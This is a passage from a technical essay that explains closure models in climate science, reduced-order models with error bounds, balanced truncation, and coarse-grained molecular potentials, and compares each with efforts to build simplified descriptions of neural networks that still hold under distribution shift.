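The positive result is harder to scale up. The rule about hierarchical heads can be applied to a single network, but Li and colleagues learned that it was reliable by training hundreds of networks and checking what each one did on the new strings. Developers cannot afford to train hundreds of copies of their largest models. Li and colleagues also expect single heads and random variation between training runs to matter less in larger models, so there would be fewer clear patterns in the heads and fewer differences between networks to predict.

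## Closure models for clouds and turbulence in a changed climate

Climate modelers can't observe the future climate, so they simulate a warmer world in fine detail, which takes a lot of computation, and test whether a simplified description built for today's climate still works there. Because they know the underlying physics, they can often work out why a description failed, which is much harder with a large neural network.

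### Why the averaged equations do not close

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes the average temperature, humidity and wind in each cell. The cells are around 50 to 100 km wide, whereas clouds can be as small as a few hundred meters, according to *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018). Clouds carry heat and water upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain, so the model has to include their effects. Models with cells small enough to simulate clouds directly need too much computation to run for more than a few simulated years.

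Averaging the exact equations over a cell leaves terms that depend on the small scales, because the equations contain products. Suppose the wind is 0 m/s in one half of a cell and 10 m/s in the other. The average wind is 5 m/s, and the average of its square is 50 m²/s². A cell with a uniform wind of 5 m/s has the same average wind, but the average of its square is 25 m²/s². Thresholds cause a similar problem. A cell with an average relative humidity of 90% may have no cloud, or half of it may be saturated and cloudy while the other half is at 80%.

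The averaged equations therefore contain quantities that the averages do not determine. A closure model, which climate modelers call a parameterization, estimates these quantities from the averages. In *Problem Reduction, Renormalization, and Memory*, Chorin and Stinis show that an obvious closure generally fails over time: averaging over all the small-scale states compatible with the current grid values, weighted by how likely they are. In one of their examples, two oscillators influence each other, and the forecaster knows the starting state of only one. The oscillations in the correct average forecast for that oscillator fade as the starting information becomes less useful. The averaged equations do well at first but then predict that the oscillations will continue forever.

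The averaged equations lack memory. Chorin and Stinis compare the problem to tracking three balls on a crowded billiard table. The second ball may hit the seventh, which nobody is tracking, and the seventh may later hit the third. The third ball's motion then depends on where the second was earlier, and the current positions of the three tracked balls do not contain that information.

### Memory in a system of two variables

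The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, a method from statistical physics, shows exactly what happens to a system when we eliminate some of its variables. Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations Using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, introduce it with a linear system of two variables. Here is one with numbers:

dx/dt = −x + y
dy/dt = −k(y − x/10).

We want to keep x and drop y. The second equation pulls y towards x/10, and k sets how quickly. Multiplying that equation by e^(kt) and integrating gives y in terms of its starting value and the history of x:

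y(t) = y(0)·e^(−kt) + (k/10) · ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) x(t − s) ds.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −x(t) + (k/10) · ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) x(t − s) ds + y(0)·e^(−kt).

The term −x(t) is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the present value of x. The integral is the memory term, which adds up past values of x, with less weight on older ones. The last term depends on the starting value of y, which someone who tracks only x does not know, so it acts like random noise. The same three kinds of term appear when we eliminate variables from a nonlinear system. The result is still exact, but computing the memory term is usually as hard as solving the original system.

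Once t is much larger than 1/k, the noise has died away and the weights in the memory term add up to nearly 1/10. Most of the weight falls within a time of about 1/k before the present, so if x hardly changes in that time, the integral is close to x/10. This gives the closure y = x/10, which turns the first equation into dx/dt = −0.9x and predicts that x decays at a rate of 0.9.

To find the true rates, we can look for solutions in which x and y both shrink like e^(−rt). This requires

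r² − (1 + k)r + 0.9k = 0.

With k = 10, the slower rate is about 0.89, close to the closure's prediction. With k = 0.1, it is about 0.09, a tenth of the prediction. The table shows x at time 5, starting from x = 1.

| | y starts at 0.1 | y starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure's prediction | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| True value, k = 10 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| True value, k = 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.70 |

The two columns differ only in the starting value of the dropped variable, y, so moving from one to the other is a distribution shift in y. The shift changes the answer by only about 10% when y is fast, because its starting value soon stops mattering, but multiplies it by more than eight when y is slow. A closure is therefore less sensitive to shifts in the variables it drops when they change much faster than the ones it keeps, a condition known as separation of time scales.

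A short test can miss the problem. With k = 0.1 and y starting at 0.1, the closure's prediction is about 5% too low at time 1 but too low by a factor of seven at time 5.

Turbulent air and water have no such gap, because eddies come in a continuous range of sizes and speeds. Parish and Duraisamy note that most turbulence closures nevertheless assume that the small scales adjust quickly, and they consider these closures inadequate for many problems. In *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction*, Price and Stinis (2018) argue that modelers must either approximate the memory term or justify neglecting it. They found that the memory term for a wave equation was very small but still necessary for accurate long-term simulations.

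A transformer may behave similarly, with layers in place of time. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a direction left out of the description keeps its value until a later layer changes it. An early layer can write information there for a much later layer to use. This resembles k = 0.1 more than k = 10, which suggests that if a description keeps only a few directions per layer, we shouldn't assume the others will settle down.

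### A neural closure in a warmer world

Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network as a closure for a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. Their reference model runs a small cloud simulation, with eight columns each 4 km wide, inside every grid cell. One year of this model gave them about 140 million training examples. The input in each example is the state of a column of air, including its temperature and humidity at 30 heights, and the output is the heating, moistening, radiation and rain that the small-scale processes produce. The nine-layer network then replaced the cloud simulations and the radiation scheme in the climate model.

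An offline test checks a closure's predictions on stored data, while an online test runs the closure inside a climate model. Online tests are harder because the closure's errors change the temperature and humidity it receives at later steps, so it can cause its own distribution shift. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (O'Gorman and Dwyer, 2018) points out that small errors could push the simulation outside the range of the training data, where the errors may become much larger.

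Rasp and colleagues' network passed the online test in the climate it was trained on. The simulation was stable for the five years they analyzed and closely matched the reference model's average climate and rainfall extremes. A separate run was stable for 50 years. The network had no memory term, because it used only the present state of the air, and no noise term, because it always gave the same output for a given input. Its heating and moistening were smoother than the reference model's, mostly near the surface and around low clouds, but this did not seem to harm the average climate.

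Rasp and colleagues then warmed some parts of the sea and cooled others, by up to 3 K relative to the training climate. The network still produced a pattern of heating similar to the reference model's, and average temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1 K of that model's. When they warmed the whole ocean by 4 K, the network failed. The band of strong heating near the equator was washed out, and unrealistic patterns developed in the air near the surface.

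A network trained only on the warmer climate did well at the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of each climate, worked in both and in the intermediate climates, spaced 1 K apart. Rasp and colleagues concluded that their method could interpolate between extremes but could not extrapolate much beyond them.

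O'Gorman and Dwyer reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of closure. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averages of outputs in the training data. They trained it to imitate an existing convection scheme, which estimates the effects of rising moist air, rather than a detailed cloud simulation. The correct output was therefore known for any input, and the rule that produced it was the same in every climate. In the training climate, the forest explained 82% of the variance in heating and moistening on new data, and it reproduced extreme rainfall when run inside the climate model.

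When the surface was 6.5 K warmer, the forest trained on the cooler climate produced changes in tropical rainfall that were much too large. Offline, it had no skill at predicting heating within about 25 degrees of the equator. Since the rule had not changed, the failure must have come from the inputs. The warm tropics had higher temperatures and higher-reaching clouds than any in the training data.

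We can estimate where such a failure will begin without knowing the correct outputs. O'Gorman and Dwyer found the latitude at which the warm climate's average temperature equals the highest average temperature in the cooler climate. That latitude was 19 degrees for air near the surface and 24 degrees for air halfway up, fairly close to where the forest lost its skill.

More surprisingly, a forest trained only on the warm climate worked well in both climates. O'Gorman and Dwyer suspected that air at middle latitudes in the warm climate resembles tropical air in the cooler one. To check, they trained a forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25 degrees from the equator. It failed in the warm climate's tropics but predicted the cooler climate's tropics well. The training data may therefore already include the conditions a model will meet after a shift, but at a different latitude,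 so "a different climate" is too crude a description of what is new to the model.

### Inputs that change little with warming

If a closure fails because its inputs leave the familiar range, one remedy is to describe the air with variables that stay in range. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three of the usual inputs:

- Specific humidity, the amount of water vapor in the air, became relative humidity, the fraction of the maximum that the air can hold. This maximum rises almost exponentially with temperature, but relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1.
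- Temperature became the buoyancy of an imaginary plume of air rising from near the surface, which depends on how the plume's temperature compares with its surroundings.
- The heat carried upwards by evaporation was rescaled by how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

They tested this on an even larger change than Rasp and colleagues had, from an ocean planet 4 K colder than the reference to one 4 K warmer. In the cold climate, the mean squared error was almost the same with the original and transformed inputs, at 172 and 169 W²/m⁴. In the warm climate, it was 2,167 with the original inputs and 422 with the transformed ones. Most of the remaining increase was unavoidable because the warm climate is harder to predict. Even a network trained there on the original inputs had an error of 362.

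With the original inputs, the network did worse in the warm climate than a linear regression, which had an error of 759. As training continued, the network's error in the warm climate grew, even though its predictions improved for the cold climate it was trained on.

Besides keeping the inputs in range, the new variables supplied a relation that the network would otherwise have had to learn. Whether vapor condenses depends on both humidity and temperature, and relative humidity already accounts for how the threshold changes as the air warms. Beucler and colleagues also found that the network with transformed inputs relied mainly on conditions near the height where it was predicting the heating, while the network with the original inputs drew on distant heights in ways that were probably not causal.

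These variables do not help with every shift. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on a cold planet with continents and tested them on an ocean planet at the same temperature setting, the transformed inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. They had chosen the transformations to cope with warming, not with the removal of land.

All of these scores come from offline tests. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, tested relative humidity online in a French climate model, using networks trained on the present climate to imitate the model's convection scheme. With the ocean 4 K warmer, the simulations were stable for five years with either measure of humidity. The typical error in rainfall rose from 0.651 mm per day in the present climate to 0.976 with the original measure, but only to 0.845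 with relative humidity. However, relative humidity made the errors in reflected sunlight worse. The benefit for rainfall was much smaller than the fivefold reduction in Beucler and colleagues' offline test, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

### Learning which variables to use

Beucler and colleagues needed expert knowledge of the atmosphere to find their variables. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) describes a way to learn such variables from data. A network called an encoder turns the temperature and humidity at each height into three numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original values from them. A separate network predicts the effects of the small-scale processes from two of these numbers. The third can hold information that the decoder needs but that differs between climates.

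Training penalizes errors in the reconstruction, errors in the predictions, and differences between the present climate and one 4 K warmer in how the two shared numbers are distributed. The reconstruction and the comparison use inputs from both climates, while the predictions are trained only on outputs from the present one. CERA therefore requires an estimate of the warmer atmosphere's state, but not of how its clouds will behave.

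Liu and O'Gorman measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. With the original inputs, the mean R² fell from 0.72 in the present climate to 0.26 in the warmer one. With relative humidity and buoyancy it fell from 0.72 to 0.46, and with CERA from 0.75 to 0.53. In a second comparison, on the outputs Beucler and colleagues had used, CERA and the expert variables did about equally well in the warmer climate. CERA was weaker near the surface, and its results varied more between training runs than those with the expert variables. Liu and O'Gorman have not yet tested CERA online.

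Matching the distributions too closely can also destroy useful information. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every input would match the two climates perfectly but be useless for prediction. Liu and O'Gorman therefore chose the strongest penalty that did not make the encoder's output collapse. Even when the distributions match without a collapse, the same numbers may correspond to different outputs in the two climates. Liu and O'Gorman acknowledge that some physical processes may have no form that stays the same as the climate warms.

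### When a closure transfers

A closure works in a new climate only if the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones and the relation between those inputs and the small-scale effects stays the same. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest failed the first condition even though the relation was fixed. The closure y = x/10 can fail the second even when x stays within its old range, because the effect of a slow y depends on its history. Chemists have a similar difficulty when they use a simplified model of molecules at a temperature other than the one they fitted it to.

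A recent study of ocean eddies gives evidence on both conditions. In *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy*, Wilder, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on different combinations of four regions of a simulated ocean to predict the energy of eddies too small for a coarser grid. A network trained only on a region with a strong, meandering current did poorly in a quiet subtropical region, where the inputs hardly overlapped with its training data. In a calmer region downstream of the current, its R² was 0.39. Adding the subtropical data to its training raised this to 0.79, probably by filling a gap in the range of inputs. Removing one of the three inputs, which compares the size of the eddies with the size of the grid cells, raised R² to about 0.8 without new data. The downstream values of that input fell in a gap in the training data.

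The same network also failed in a region near the pole, although the inputs there overlapped with its training data about as much as those downstream did. Wilder and colleagues suggest that their definition of eddy energy was the cause. In the other regions, it covered motions smaller than a grid cell, which is roughly 20 to 26 km wide. In the polar region, it covered only motions smaller than about 9 km, so the network predicted too much energy. When they doubled that limit, the predictions matched. If they are right, the inputs resembled the training data but their relation to the output had changed, so comparing input distributions could not have revealed the problem.

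Wilder and colleagues call generalization a significant challenge for the adoption of machine learning schemes. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports progress in online tests after a public competition to design better networks, but it also says that instability and inconsistent online results have limited the use of learned closures for long-term climate projections. The most dependable way to improve generalization is still to train on simulations of several climates, which requires trusting those simulations.

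Another option is to stop using the closure in conditions it can't handle. Wilder and colleagues describe a scheme, presented in *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), that returns to a conventional physics-based closure when the inputs are unfamiliar. This addresses the first condition but not necessarily the second. In their polar region, a check based only on unfamiliar inputs might have failed to detect the wrong predictions.

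## Reduced-order models and their error bounds

Engineers who simplify simulations can often check the simplified answer by putting it into the full equations and measuring how far it is from satisfying them. This is a better check than whether the inputs look familiar. For some kinds of equation, the measurement gives a proven upper bound on the error.

Emergency planners may want to know where chlorine leaking from a chemical plant would go in many possible winds. In *Intrusive and Non-Intrusive Model Order Reduction for Airborne Contaminant Transport*, Kühn, Bonari and colleagues (2026) simulated the wind around groups of buildings with real layouts. Their larger model had about 72,000 unknowns and took about nine seconds for each wind speed, even though the flow was smooth and two-dimensional. They replaced it with reduced-order models that had at most 20 unknowns, and the fastest model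 took 0.004 seconds.

### From thousands of unknowns to a few dozen

Many simulations come down to a system of linear equations,

A(μ)u = f(μ),

where u is a list of N unknowns, such as the temperature at every point of a grid, and μ is a parameter, such as the conductivity of a material. Engineers begin by solving the full system for a few values of μ. They call these solutions snapshots.

Next they extract a basis, a small set of patterns v1, ..., vn, called modes, whose weighted sums can approximate any of the snapshots. The usual method is proper orthogonal decomposition, which applies singular value decomposition to the snapshots, as Friedman and colleagues did to keys and queries. The simplified solution has the form Vc, where V is the matrix whose columns are the modes and c lists the amount of each mode.

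There are now n unknowns but still N equations, and usually no choice of c satisfies them all. What is left over is the residual,

r = f − AVc.

Engineers choose c so that the residual is perpendicular to every mode, which gives n equations for n unknowns. This step, called Galerkin projection, uses the full equations at the new value of μ to determine how much of each mode to use. The snapshots determine only which modes are available.

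The method works when the solutions for different parameters lie close to a low-dimensional space. Jiang, Chen and Narayan (2017), in *Offline-Enhanced Reduced Basis Method through adaptive construction of the Surrogate Parameter Domain*, give this as the basic reason that such reductions are accurate for many equations of interest. Solutions for flows with a high Reynolds number, in which inertia is much stronger than friction, fit such a space less well and may need many more modes.

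### A bound from the full equations

The residual measures how badly the simplified solution fits the equations. To bound the error, we also need to know how large the error can be when the residual is small. For a building, the residual is a set of unbalanced forces and the error is a displacement. If the building is stiff in every direction, small forces can't produce a large displacement.

The mathematical version of stiffness is coercivity. The system is coercive if there is a number α above zero such that

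eᵀAe ≥ α|e|² for every vector e,

where |e| is the length of e. Let e be the error u − Vc. Since Au = f, multiplying the error by A gives the residual:

Ae = Au − AVc = f − AVc = r.

Combining the two facts gives

α|e|² ≤ eᵀAe = eᵀr ≤ |e||r|,

and dividing by α|e| gives

|e| ≤ |r|/α.

The error is therefore at most the size of the residual divided by the stability constant α. If α is hard to compute, any known positive lower bound can replace it. The error bound can be computed without the true solution u.

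Suppose two unknowns satisfy 2x = p and 5y = q, and q was zero in every snapshot, so the basis contains only x. At a new input with q = 1, the reduced model still predicts y = 0, which leaves a residual of 1 in the second equation. The stability constant is the smaller coefficient, 2, so the error is at most 1/2 = 0.5. The true error is 0.2, because y should be 1/5.

The variable y resembles b in the a + 2b network, but here the residual shows the omission at the first input where it matters, so nobody has to think of trying an unusual value. Unlike the density-ratio bound, the residual bound also applies to inputs absent from the old data. A poor choice of snapshots makes the residual larger, but the bound still holds.

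*An Introduction to POD-Greedy-Galerkin Reduced Basis Method* (Siena, Girfoglio and Rozza, 2022) also proves a limit on how loose the bound can be. If A never stretches a vector by more than a factor of γ, the bound is at most γ/α times the true error. In the example, γ/α is 5/2, and the bound of 0.5 is exactly 2.5 times the true error.

The bound can also guide the choice of snapshots. In a greedy search, engineers compute it for many parameter values, run the full simulation where it is largest, add that solution to the basis and repeat. Buhr, Engwer and colleagues (2014), in *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations*, did this for heat flowing through a square plate made of four blocks, each with its own conductivity. They reduced a model on a grid of half a million triangles to 35 dimensions. For 20 new random sets of conductivities and basis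 sizes from 10 to 35, the bound was between about 2.0 and 4.8 times the true error.

### Where the residual bound runs into trouble

Bounding the error requires both the residual and a positive lower bound on α at the new parameter value. If α is tiny, the error can be large even when the residual is small. For problems that are stable but not coercive, such as sound scattering off an object, a related constant takes the place of α. In *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator* (2018), Casenave, Ern and Lelièvre studied a case in which this constant was about 10⁻⁶. The usual formula could not certify errors below about 10⁻⁴, however accurate the reduced model became.

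Rounding errors cause that floor. The usual formula expands the squared length of the residual into a sum of terms computed in advance, which avoids working with all N unknowns at each new parameter. When the residual is small, these large terms nearly cancel, leaving rounding errors. In Buhr and colleagues' heat problem, the formula stopped improving at a relative error of about 10⁻⁷, and with 35 dimensions it overestimated the error by a factor of one to two million. Organizing the same calculation differently solved the problem.

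The fast calculation also needs A(μ) to be a sum of fixed matrices, each multiplied by a number that depends on μ. Otherwise engineers have to approximate it by such a sum. Jiang and colleagues point out that a greedy search takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Buhr and colleagues searched five values of each of four conductivities, or 625 combinations. With five values of each of 20 parameters, there would be about 95 trillion.

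The most serious restriction for neural networks is linearity. The step Ae = r relied on A(u − Vc) = Au − AVc. We can still compute a residual for nonlinear equations, but we need a further argument to show that a small residual implies a small error. In every case, the bound compares the reduced model with the full simulation, which may itself describe the plate or the wind poorly.

### Dropping by variance or by influence

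Proper orthogonal decomposition keeps the modes that explain the most variance. Siena and colleagues state that the average squared error in rebuilding the snapshots from these modes equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, which are the variances of the discarded modes. No other basis of the same size gives a smaller error on those snapshots. But this guarantee covers only the snapshots. In the two-variable example, the formula would correctly give an error of zero, because y was zero in every snapshot.

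Fluid flow gives a realistic example. In *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, Taira, Hemati and colleagues (2019) analyzed 325 snapshots of the regular swirls behind a cylinder and found that eight modes captured 99.97% of the fluctuations' energy. They note that the modes are optimal for the data supplied and warn that a disturbed flow may need others.

Balanced truncation instead considers both how strongly the inputs move a variable and how strongly that variable affects later outputs. It applies to linear systems of the form

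dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx,

where u is now the input over time, x the internal state and y the output. The method changes coordinates so that the two kinds of strength are equal for each variable. Their common value is the variable's Hankel singular value, σ. Engineers then drop the variables with the smallest values.

Suppose a system has two separate parts, each with its own input and output:

ds/dt = −s + 10u1, with output 0.01s
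dw/dt = −w + 0.1u2, with output 10w.

After equal brief impulses to both inputs, s starts at 10 and w at 0.1. Variance scales with the square of these values, so s accounts for 99.99% of it, and proper orthogonal decomposition would drop w. But the output from s starts at 0.1, while the output from w starts at 1. The Hankel singular values are 0.05 for s and 0.5 for w, so balanced truncation drops s.

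If the variables are in order of their Hankel singular values and we keep the first r of n, then

size of output error ≤ 2(σ(r+1) + ... + σ(n)) × size of input.

Here the size of a signal is the square root of its energy, which is the integral of its square over time. In the example, dropping s produces an output error of at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times the size of the input. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits the bound to Enns in 1984 and notes that it is exact when only one singular value is dropped. No model with r variables can have a worst-case error below σ(r+1), so when the singular values fall quickly, balanced truncation is close to the best possible. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* explains that engineers can also start from the largest error they can accept and keep as many variables as it requires.

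If the system is stable and starts from rest, the bound holds for every input of finite energy, so no shift in the inputs can invalidate it. However, Zhang and Li (2024) point out in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* that the bound assumes exact values for the matrices that measure the two kinds of strength. For large systems, engineers can only approximate these matrices, so the classical bound does not strictly apply.

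Ilak and Rowley (2007), in *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*, compared variance-ranked modes with balanced modes on a flow between parallel walls. They used equations with 133,120 variables, linearized around the smooth flow, and followed the response to a localized push in the middle of the channel. The first five variance-ranked modes held 99.72% of the energy. Modes four to nine added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, but the tenth, with only 0.025% of the energy, improved it significantly. A model with three balanced modes captured the growth of the disturbance very well after an initial period.

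The first three balanced modes spanned nearly the same space as the first three variance-ranked modes. Ilak and Rowley attribute the difference in performance to how each method calculates the amount of each mode in the full flow. The variance-based method projects the flow perpendicularly onto its modes, while the balanced method uses a second set of directions that reflect influence on the output. Two descriptions can therefore keep nearly the same directions and make very different predictions.

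They then changed the system itself by raising the Reynolds number from 2,000 to 3,000, while keeping the modes from the original flow. The variance-based model with 17 modes predicted that the disturbance would grow without limit, although the full linear system remained stable. The balanced model with three modes stayed close to the full system. This is encouraging evidence for choosing variables by influence, but no theorem guaranteed the result, because the balanced truncation bound covers new inputs to the same system and a new Reynolds number changes the matrix A.

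To measure influence, engineers also have to run the adjoint equations, which trace effects on the output back to their sources. According to the survey *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017), this requirement makes the method difficult or impossible to use with experimental measurements. Neural networks don't have this difficulty, because the backpropagation that trains them already traces effects backwards.

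### Wind models at twice the speed

Kühn and colleagues tested two kinds of reduced model outside the range of their snapshots. They built the models from 50 simulations with winds between 0.5 and 10.15 m/s, then tried them at up to 20 m/s. Both kinds used modes from proper orthogonal decomposition. One projected the flow equations onto the modes, as described above. The other estimated the amount of each mode by interpolating between the snapshots, without using the equations.

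Both models had small errors within the original range. At about 11 m/s, just outside it, the largest error rose by about two orders of magnitude for the projected model and about four for the interpolated one. At higher speeds, both models' errors grew and the difference between them shrank. Adding modes still improved the projected model at these speeds but improved the interpolated one only slightly.

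The equations therefore helped most just beyond the wind speeds in the original data. Further out, the projected model could still only combine patterns from slower winds, but faster winds produce new patterns because the flow equations are nonlinear.

The projected model contained a second approximation fitted to the old data. Computing the nonlinear term exactly requires the full grid, so the model computed it at a few points and filled in the rest from patterns in the snapshots. With 20 modes, this version found no solution at the two highest speeds, even when Kühn and colleagues doubled the number of patterns. Computing the term exactly restored a solution but made the model too slow to be useful. When the projected model finds no solution, the user at least knows it has failed, whereas the interpolated model returns a wind field at any speed, whether or not it is accurate.

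Kühn and colleagues measured these errors by running the full simulation at the test speeds. These measurements do not bound the error at speeds in between.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Each layer of a deep network computes its activations h from the previous layer's activations using a known function F. Substituting a simplified network's activations ĥ into the full network's equations leaves a residual at each layer, which is the difference between the simplified layer's output and F(ĥ), where ĥ is the input to that layer.

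Suppose that this residual is never larger than ε, and that no layer stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor K. Such a K is called a Lipschitz bound. The error after a layer then has two parts, the new residual and the old error after the layer has stretched or shrunk it:

new error ≤ ε + K × old error.

Starting from no error, this gives, after n layers,

error ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + ... + Kⁿ⁻¹).

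The table shows the result for 30 layers with a residual of 0.01 at each.

| Largest stretch per layer, K | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | about 3,800 |

If every layer shrinks errors, those from earlier layers fade and the bound stays below 0.1 however many layers there are. If layers can amplify errors by half (K = 1.5), the first layer's error contributes most to the bound, because it may grow in all 29 layers that follow. This is the residual bound with all 30 layers treated as one large system. At K = 1.5, the number that replaces the stability constant is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, not far from the constant in Casenave and colleagues' acoustics problem.

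If the original and simplified networks both output probabilities, their outputs cannot differ by more than 1, so an error bound of 3,800 is true but excludes nothing. The actual error may still be tiny, so the bound does not show that the simplified network is bad.

The bound becomes so large because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it can. For example, a network might have two numbers per layer, with odd layers doubling the first and halving the second, and even layers doing the reverse. Each layer can double an error, so multiplying the factors for 30 layers allows an error in the input to grow about a billionfold. But the network returns its input unchanged, because each even layer undoes the odd layer before it. The bound misses this cancellation because the factors don't include the direction in which each layer stretches.

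Real transformers show the same gap. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights during training so they could calculate a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. They also had to modify attention, because the standard version has no finite bound over all inputs. Their 145-million-parameter transformer matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary one at predicting text, but its Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case.

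A network can be trained to have a small bound, but its accuracy suffers. A version with a bound below 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy. Some loss is expected, because preventing a network from amplifying errors also prevents it from amplifying small but important differences between inputs. If each of the 30 layers multiplies distances by 0.9, two inputs end up at most about 4% as far apart as they began.

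The bound also requires ε to limit a simplified layer's error for whatever activations the new inputs produce, including those that earlier simplifications have already distorted. Interpretability researchers usually measure the average error over familiar activations instead. Balanced truncation can supply the required limit for some networks. State space models, an alternative to transformers, contain linear systems that carry information along a sequence. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, took these systems out during training, dropped the variables with small Hankel singular values, and put the smaller systems back.

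The bound on each linear system still holds when the text or images change. But nonlinear functions lie between the systems, so we would again have to multiply stretching factors to bound the final output. The guarantee also applies directly only when the system's matrices are fixed, but in newer "selective" models they depend on the input. In one version of their method, Chahine and colleagues check accuracy on held-out data after each reduction and undo the reduction if accuracy falls. That check works only for inputs like the held-out data.

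The residual also saves less computation in a network than in a simulation. For the heat problem, checking a simplified answer is much faster than solving the full system. For a network, computing the residuals means running every full layer once, which takes about as much computation as running the network and seeing its actual output. A bound is therefore useful mainly when it covers a whole set of inputs that nobody has run. A tight bound must also account for how the layers combine, as some proofs about whole networks try to do. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, so researchers have to choose between bounds that are quick to compute but may not rule anything out and tighter ones that take more computation.

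## Coarse-grained molecules and the renormalization group

Error bounds limit how wrong a simplification can be, but they don't explain why dropping most of a system's details often causes so little error. In physics, renormalization partly explains this for systems made of many similar parts. Chemists simplify molecules by averaging over atoms, and they know in detail how an average that is accurate at one temperature becomes inaccurate at another.

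### Beads instead of atoms

A hexane molecule has a chain of six carbon atoms. *Coarse-grained conformational surface hopping* (Rudzinski and Bereau, 2020) represents it by three beads, each standing for two neighboring carbons. Simulating fewer particles takes less computation, but it requires a new rule for the energy of each arrangement of beads.

Many arrangements of the atoms fit the same arrangement of beads. At temperature T, an atomic arrangement with energy U occurs with probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT sets the scale of random thermal energy. To make each bead arrangement R occur as often as it does in the full system, we give it the effective energy

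W(R) = −kT ln(sum of exp(−U/kT) over all atomic arrangements that fit R).

Chemists call W the potential of mean force, because its slope gives the average force on the beads.

If a bead has two hidden states, with energies 0 and D, the formula becomes W = −kT ln(1 + exp(−D/kT)). With D = 1, the effective energy W falls from about −0.001 at kT = 0.2 to −0.31 at kT = 1 and −3.0 at kT = 5, even though the two hidden energies stay fixed.

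Suppose the two hidden states have energies 0 and 1 when the bead touches a neighbor, and both have energy 0 when it doesn't. Forces depend only on differences in W, and touching raises W by kT ln 2 − kT ln(1 + exp(−1/kT)). The table compares this increase with the average energy that touching adds.

| kT | Cost that gives the right frequency of contact | Cost that gives the right average energy |
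|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

At low temperature, contact adds almost no energy but leaves the bead with one usable state instead of two, which makes contact half as likely.

The change down each column is an example of the transferability problem, in which a potential fitted at one temperature or density fails at another. If we fit the contact penalty at kT = 1 and use it at kT = 0.2, the model predicts that contact is 0.15 times as likely as it would be with no penalty, but the true factor is 0.50.

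The difference between the two numbers in each row is an example of the representability problem, in which no single potential gives all of a system's properties, even at one temperature and density. Collecting more data at that temperature can't solve it, because both numbers are already exact.

### Simplified water

Johnson, Head-Gordon and Louis tested both problems on a standard simulated model of water in *Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials*. They replaced each molecule with one round particle whose interactions depend only on distance. At each temperature and density, they adjusted the potential until the distances between particles matched those between oxygen atoms in the full model. Henderson's theorem shows that at most one such potential can match these distances, apart from an added constant. Any remaining errors therefore came from the simplification,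 not from a poor choice of potential.

The simplified water had the right compressibility, which follows from the distances between molecules, but the wrong pressure and energy. In some conditions, switching to the potential derived for a higher density lowered the pressure, which is physically impossible. The simplified model also packed too many particles into tight triangles.

The simplified model did better on a property that nobody had fitted. At some densities, water molecules move more easily when the water is compressed. The simplified particles moved about ten times too fast, but their speed rose and fell at nearly the same densities as in the full model. This worked only when Johnson and colleagues used a different potential for each density. When they used any one of the potentials at all densities, the effect disappeared.

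Johnson and colleagues also calculated how much two fits can differ in a simpler fluid, where any three nearby particles have energy beyond that of their pairs. A potential that covers only pairs has to include this extra energy in its pair terms. Fitting the total energy assigns a third of it to each of the three pairs, while fitting the distances assigns all of it to each pair, because moving one particle changes the whole amount. The two corrections therefore differ by a factor of three when the density is low and the three-particle forces are weak. At higher densities the difference may be larger or smaller. The factor of three is a theoretical result, which they did not measure in water.

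Descriptions of neural networks can have a representability problem too. The 32 directions that kept 99% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer reproduced the activations well but the predictions badly. Each measure needs its own test, because a good match on one is little evidence of a good match on another.

One remedy is to restore some of what the averaging removed. John (2016), in *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials*, added terms for whole pairs and triplets of molecules to models of methanol and benzene. The models could then match both the structure and the forces, but they required more computation.

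Rudzinski and Bereau instead kept a label for the molecule's hidden shape and used a separate set of forces for each label. For a nearby temperature or a different mixture of molecules, they kept the forces fixed and adjusted only how often each label occurred. The results agreed well with simulations of all the atoms. In the two-state example, this means recording which state the bead is in. The energies 0 and 1 then hold at every temperature, and only the frequencies of the states change.

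### Why some details stop mattering

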